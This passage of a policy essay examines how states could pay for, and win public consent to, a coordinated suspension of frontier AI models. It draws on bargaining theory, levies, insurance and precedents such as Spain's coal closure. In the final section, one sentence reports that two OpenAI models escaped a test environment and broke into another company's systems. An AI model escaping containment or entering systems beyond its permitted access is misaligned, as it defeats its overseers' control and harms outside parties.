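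B would keep its own models off during those three days. If A has restarted, the wait would cost B about $100 million, which is a reasonable price for avoiding the risk of ending a $3 billion bargain over a false alarm.

### How hold-up shows itself

Hold-up can look like an honest complaint about costs, since both may involve a request for more money halfway through. Suppose the three states are 30 days into the repair, with equal daily payments. A says its experts now think the flaw is less dangerous, so the repair is worth only $1.5 billion to it. Finishing would cost A another $2 billion net of payments, so it asks for an extra $0.5 billion. B still has $3.25 billion to gain from finishing and will probably pay. But if A actually still values the repair at $5 billion, it would have finished without the extra money.

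Suspicious demands tend to come when the other side has most to lose, with no new cost that an assessor can confirm. They may also raise a new subject. From 1998 Congress required the president to certify progress in talks on North Korea's missiles, as well as its nuclear programme, before releasing money to KEDO. The 1994 agreement had not mentioned missiles. Japan withheld its 200,000-ton share of the 2007 aid because North Korea had not resolved its past abductions of Japanese citizens. Both concerns were serious, but North Korea could reasonably say that the terms had changed after it began to comply.

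A party may also engage in hold-up without announcing it, as KEDO did with its deliberate slowdown. An unexplained delay in admitting inspectors or approving a payment can serve the same purpose.

Lithuania's requests for more money are a different case, because it had already closed Ignalina and could no longer threaten to keep a reactor running. The EU's problem there was weak cost control.

The states can limit hold-up by fixing the price for all 60 days and allowing changes only for costs that the independent assessor confirms. They should also switch off their models at the same time and keep them ready to restart at similar speed. If A could restart in an hour and B needed two weeks, A's threat to leave would be much stronger than B's.

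## Raising the money and winning consent

Before A switches anything off, B must deposit $1.5 billion and C $0.5 billion with the neutral bank. C also wants $400 million for its own users. The two governments could raise this money from taxpayers, AI companies or AI users, and voters can punish them for a choice they think is unfair.

### Four views of who should pay

Charging the company whose model caused the alarm gives every provider a reason to test its models more carefully, and it spares people who had no part in the danger. But it can be hard to decide who caused the alarm, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A provider that had caused a disaster might also be bankrupt by the time it was charged.

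If the people who gain from a suspension pay for it, nobody has to pay more than their added safety is worth. On the same reasoning, the fishers who stayed in the Pacific groundfish fishery are repaying the loan that bought out those who left. But this can mean that people pay a neighbour to stop endangering them, which looks like rewarding the neighbour. Safety is also hard to observe, so everyone who benefits can claim to benefit very little.

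Governments could instead charge those best able to pay, as the ozone treaty does by using the United Nations scale of assessments. A billion dollars matters less to a rich country than to a poor one, and national income is already on record, which leaves little to dispute. The weakness is that this method ignores conduct, so a careful rich state would pay more than a reckless poor one.

The last possible source of money is the authority that orders the suspension, whether or not the law obliges it to pay. Having to pay would make officials more careful, but it may also make them wait too long, especially if the order protects people in other countries whose governments pay nothing.

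The table applies each view to the $9 billion that the suspension costs the three states. It measures responsibility for the danger by sales of the strongest models, so A has five-sixths of it. It assumes that A has 60 per cent of the three states' combined income, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. In the last row, A and B cover their own losses and share C's in proportion to their sales.

| Billions of dollars | A bears | B bears | C bears | A's gain |
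|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who created the danger | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Those who benefit | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Those best able to pay | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| The authority that orders it | 6.8 | 2.2 | 0 | −1.8 |

Only splitting the cost by benefit produces a suspension, because A can refuse to sign. This is uncomfortable because B and C pay even though A's firms created most of the danger, and B and C may well point this out. The other views are more useful within each state, where a government can tax people who would never pay voluntarily.

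### Taxes, levies and insurance

General taxation suits the part of the bill that pays for everyone's safety, including that of people who never use AI. It is also the quickest source, because a government can borrow against future tax revenue almost immediately. But a parliament has to approve the money, and a deal can suffer if it doesn't, as happened when the US Congress was reluctant to pay for North Korea's reactors.

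A standing levy on AI revenue would collect the money before any alarm. The strongest models in A and B earn $120 million a day, or nearly $44 billion a year. If we round that down to $40 billion, a 1 per cent levy would raise $400 million a year and take five years to collect the $2 billion that A needs. If revenue grew by half each year, the fund would have $1.9 billion after three years.

If a suspension happened in the first year, the fund would have to borrow. At 5 per cent interest, the levy would repay $2 billion in just under six years. The levy could be much lower in the long run. If a $2 billion suspension happens about once in twenty years, the average cost is $100 million a year, which a levy of 0.25 per cent would cover.

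Most of the $40 billion goes to A's own providers, however, so most of this levy would be A's money going back to A. A 1 per cent levy on B's strongest models, which earn $7.3 billion a year, would take about twenty years to raise B's $1.5 billion. B and C would do better to tax sales to customers in their own territory, wherever the provider is based. If those customers account for a quarter of the $40 billion, a 4 per cent levy on these sales would raise $2 billion in five years. Providers would probably pass much of the levy on in higher prices, so C's hospitals would pay part of it.

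The levy could also partly follow the principle that whoever creates the danger should pay, since a single rate would make careful firms pay for careless ones. Providers whose models had passed an agreed safety test might pay 0.5 per cent, and other providers 1.5 per cent.

A 1 per cent levy on revenue would have cost Anthropic $170 million in the third quarter of 2026, when it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Absorbing the whole amount would have raised the loss to $737 million, while passing it on would have added 20 cents to a $20 subscription. At that level of sales, Anthropic alone would contribute $680 million a year and could fill a $2 billion fund in about three years.

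A single demand for $2 billion would be harder to meet, since it is about three and a half times the quarterly loss and would come while the company's best models were off. A levy on revenue poses a similar but smaller problem, because a company owes it even when it makes no profit. The burden would be heaviest for young providers that spend far more than they earn.

Providers that keep running during a suspension are an obvious source of extra money, because the suspension sends them customers. Suppose a small company in B, whose models are too weak for the agreement to cover, sells an extra $300 million of service in the 60 days. If half of that is running cost, it gains $150 million. B could charge a third of the gain and collect $50 million, leaving the company with a good reason to serve the new customers. Taking the whole gain would be a mistake, because displaced users need such providers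 to expand. B would also struggle to separate the extra sales from ordinary growth, and it could tax the profits of a provider in D, which is outside the agreement, only on sales within B.

Insurance can put the money in place on the first day. C could issue a catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose their money if a named disaster happens. Investors would place $400 million in a trust, and C would take it if its users lost the service. If the chance of a suspension is 5 per cent a year, the average yearly loss is $20 million. Investors with little data would want more than that. At $40 million a year, C's premiums would add up to the full $400 million after ten years without a suspension.

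The bond would work for an order like the one in June 2026, which C could neither cause nor prevent. It would not work for the invented case, because C would be paying A $0.5 billion to bring about the event that releases the bond, and no sensible investor would cover a loss that the policyholder had helped to cause. For the same reason, A cannot insure itself.

### The fund for Ecuador's oil

Ecuador tried to raise money by asking those who would benefit to contribute. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered not to drill the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields in the Amazon, which lie partly beneath Yasuní National Park. The plan became known as the Yasuní-ITT initiative. The fields held about 846 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's reserves. In return, Ecuador wanted the rest of the world to pay $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what it expected to earn by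 drilling.

The price was low, at a little over $4 a barrel, or about $9 for each of the 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that the oil would have released. The United Nations Development Programme opened a trust fund in August 2010, and contributors would receive certificates that Ecuador would have to honour if it ever drilled.

In August 2013 Correa cancelled the plan. The fund had received $13.3 million, or 0.37 per cent of the target, and donors had pledged another $116 million. Drilling in the fields began in 2016.

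No donor could expect its own contribution to save the forest, and each could wait for others without losing anything. Some also disliked the principle. Germany had supported the plan early on, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, objected to paying a country for not doing something. Correa kept a backup plan to drill, which made sense for a poor country but gave donors another reason to doubt that the oil would stay in the ground.

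B is in a better position than any of those donors because it knows that A will not suspend without its money and that B will still gain $1.5 billion after paying. A fund that depended on fifty states would face the same problem as Ecuador. It would need either fixed shares or pledges that fall due only when the total reaches the target.

In a referendum in August 2023, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to end drilling in the fields, even though no foreign payment was on offer. So people sometimes consent to a costly closure without being paid, which leaves open how much difference payment makes.

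### Spain's coal agreement

The best evidence that a payment package can win votes comes from Spain. In 2018 a new Socialist government wanted to close the country's remaining coal mines, most of them in Asturias, León and Teruel. The mines directly employed fewer than 1,700 people. They depended on subsidies, and EU rules required uncompetitive mines that received subsidies to close by the end of that year.

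The government negotiated for six weeks with unions, mining companies and the provinces. On 24 October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and access to retraining. The agreement set aside €250 million in support and investment for the mining areas up to 2027. That is about €149,000 for each job lost, though much of it went to local businesses and restoring the land.

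In Spain's April 2019 general election, the Socialists' share of the vote rose about 1.8 percentage points more in 108 municipalities near the mines than in 416 others in the same three provinces. The party's vote share had moved in parallel in the two groups at elections from 2008 to 2016, so the agreement to close the mines is the likely cause. Adjusting for unemployment, education, age and population barely changed the gap. The result is surprising because the party had just promised to shut the area's best-known industry, and governments usually lose votes where jobs disappear.

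Cash for individual miners does not seem to explain the party's gain in votes, since the party did no better in municipalities with more miners. The gain was larger in Asturias, where 31 per cent of mining workers belonged to a union, compared with about 20 per cent in León and Teruel. Union officials had held local meetings to explain the deal, and people trusted them. But Asturias may differ from the other two provinces in other ways, so the evidence on the unions' role is weaker than the evidence on the gain.

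The mines were already failing, which made the bargain easier. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. An AI service is growing when the government suspends it, so its owners and users have more to lose by agreeing. The election also came before most of the closures, so voters were judging a promise. But a miner loses a job for good, while an AI user expects the service back in 60 days.

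### How voters would divide the money

In *Creating Climate Coalitions* (2022), Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley asked people in the United States and India how they would spend the revenue from a climate policy that raised energy prices. Respondents divided it among workers who would lose fossil-fuel jobs, protection against climate damage, green energy, and equal payments to all taxpayers. The American samples were 3,702 people from the general population, 516 from coal regions and 1,428 from coastal areas that depend on oil and gas. In India the researchers interviewed more than 5,000 people in similar groups.

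People in coal regions gave workers the largest share of the money, 35 per cent in the United States and 32 per cent in India. The general public gave the most to green energy, 34 per cent in both countries, and gave workers a little over a fifth in the United States and about a quarter in India. When explaining their choices in their own words, 32 per cent of Americans in coal regions mentioned family, schools, local shops or the community, compared with 4 per cent of the general public.

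This survey shows how voters would share out an existing fund, which is easier than asking them to pay into one. In a later paper, Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley tested support for climate payments that could go to another country. They showed 2,006 Americans pairs of plans with randomly chosen features and asked which they preferred. Setting aside 15 per cent of the money for people harmed by climate change or climate policy raised support by about ten percentage points. Support fell by about eight points for each extra 1 per cent of a household's monthly budget that the plan cost, and rose by eleven points if 90 per cent of rich countries were doing the same.

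Indian respondents, answering as citizens of a country that would receive the money, also favoured plans with compensation. They preferred monitoring by both governments to no monitoring, which is encouraging for a scheme that needs inspectors in A. In a further experiment, Americans and Indians both cared far more about whether the other country was an ally and a democracy than about its economy. If B's voters regard A as a rival, it will be hard to win their support for paying A $1.5 billion, even though B gains from the deal.

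A's government also has a problem with its voters. It receives $2 billion, while its providers lose $1.8 billion and its users lose $4.2 billion. If it compensates the providers in full, it has $0.2 billion left for users, or less than five cents for each dollar they lose. The coal surveys suggest that the public accepts help for people who lose their livelihood, but respondents weren't asked about compensating mine owners.

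### When an offer of money backfires

Payment can also reduce consent. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear-waste site in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When the offer included a yearly payment to each resident, only 24.6 per cent said yes. In a survey of 206 people elsewhere, acceptance fell from 41 to 27.4 per cent with payment. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) summarises these results from the economists' 1997 paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives*, and adds that the size of the offer, up to $8,700 a person, made no difference.

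Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that many residents had agreed out of civic duty, and the money made the decision feel like a sale instead. But that payment was hypothetical, and residents accepted a real one in 1994, when the village of Wolfenschiessen agreed to host a site at nearby Wellenberg under a deal worth 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, according to Année Politique Suisse. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63 per cent voted to accept the company that would build it.

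The site never opened, because the surrounding canton of Nidwalden also had to approve it. In June 1995, 52.5 per cent of the canton's voters rejected it. In 2002, 57.5 per cent rejected a smaller test project, although the village was still in favour, according to NEI Magazine. The canton's electricity company stood to receive free power worth another 3.5 million francs a year, but the canton had well over ten times as many people as the village. Payment seems to have been compatible with consent where each person's share was large, but it did little to win over neighbours who had the same worries and got a small share.

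Other studies disagree about whether payments increase acceptance. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990) and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Opposition depended on how serious people thought the risk was to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy. In *The effect of financial compensation on the acceptance of power lines*, Simora analysed about 10,000 answers from a randomised experiment in Germany and found that payments to the community had no effect, while payments to households lowered acceptance. Another version of the paper, *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines* (2017), suggests that the offer itself may have alerted people to possible harm.

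By contrast, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, found in a randomised experiment that financial incentives reduced people's reluctance to accept nuclear power when the waste would be stored near them. Without incentives, people were less willing to accept nuclear power if the waste would be stored nearby.

These studies asked people to live beside something they feared, whereas a suspension takes away something people use, and the payment makes up for a loss they can see. Users are therefore probably closer to the Spanish miners than to the Swiss villagers. The Swiss result may apply better to providers. A company whose staff want to stop a dangerous model because they think it is right might, if paid, start to treat stopping as a service with a daily price. No experiment has tested this on AI companies, but the possibility is a reason not to pay a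 provider more than it loses.

### Public opinion and the developers' statement

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of Americans supported a pause in AI development. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed. These polls are weak evidence of support for a payment scheme, because the questions did not mention any cost. PauseAI's proposal for a treaty and an international agency also does not discuss who would pay.

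Public money for AI companies is much less popular in Washington. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees. There appears to be no published poll on whether voters would compensate AI companies for a suspension. The reaction to Friar suggests payments to hospitals and small firms would be easier to defend.

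The developers set out what they want in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

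In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full four-paragraph text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not mention what a slowdown would cost, who would lose by it, or whether anyone should be paid. The letter covers the development of new models and does not address switching off services that people already use.

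Leaving money out probably helped to gather signatures, and a request for research into tools does not need a budget for compensation. But the omission matters more as the proposals become firmer. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026) calls on the laboratories to set up a pacing framework by mutual agreement. Laboratories that negotiate one will have to decide what happens to a member that loses more than the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the July statement, so a government could reasonably ask them to start paying a 1 per cent levy now, while their models are running and the cost is small.
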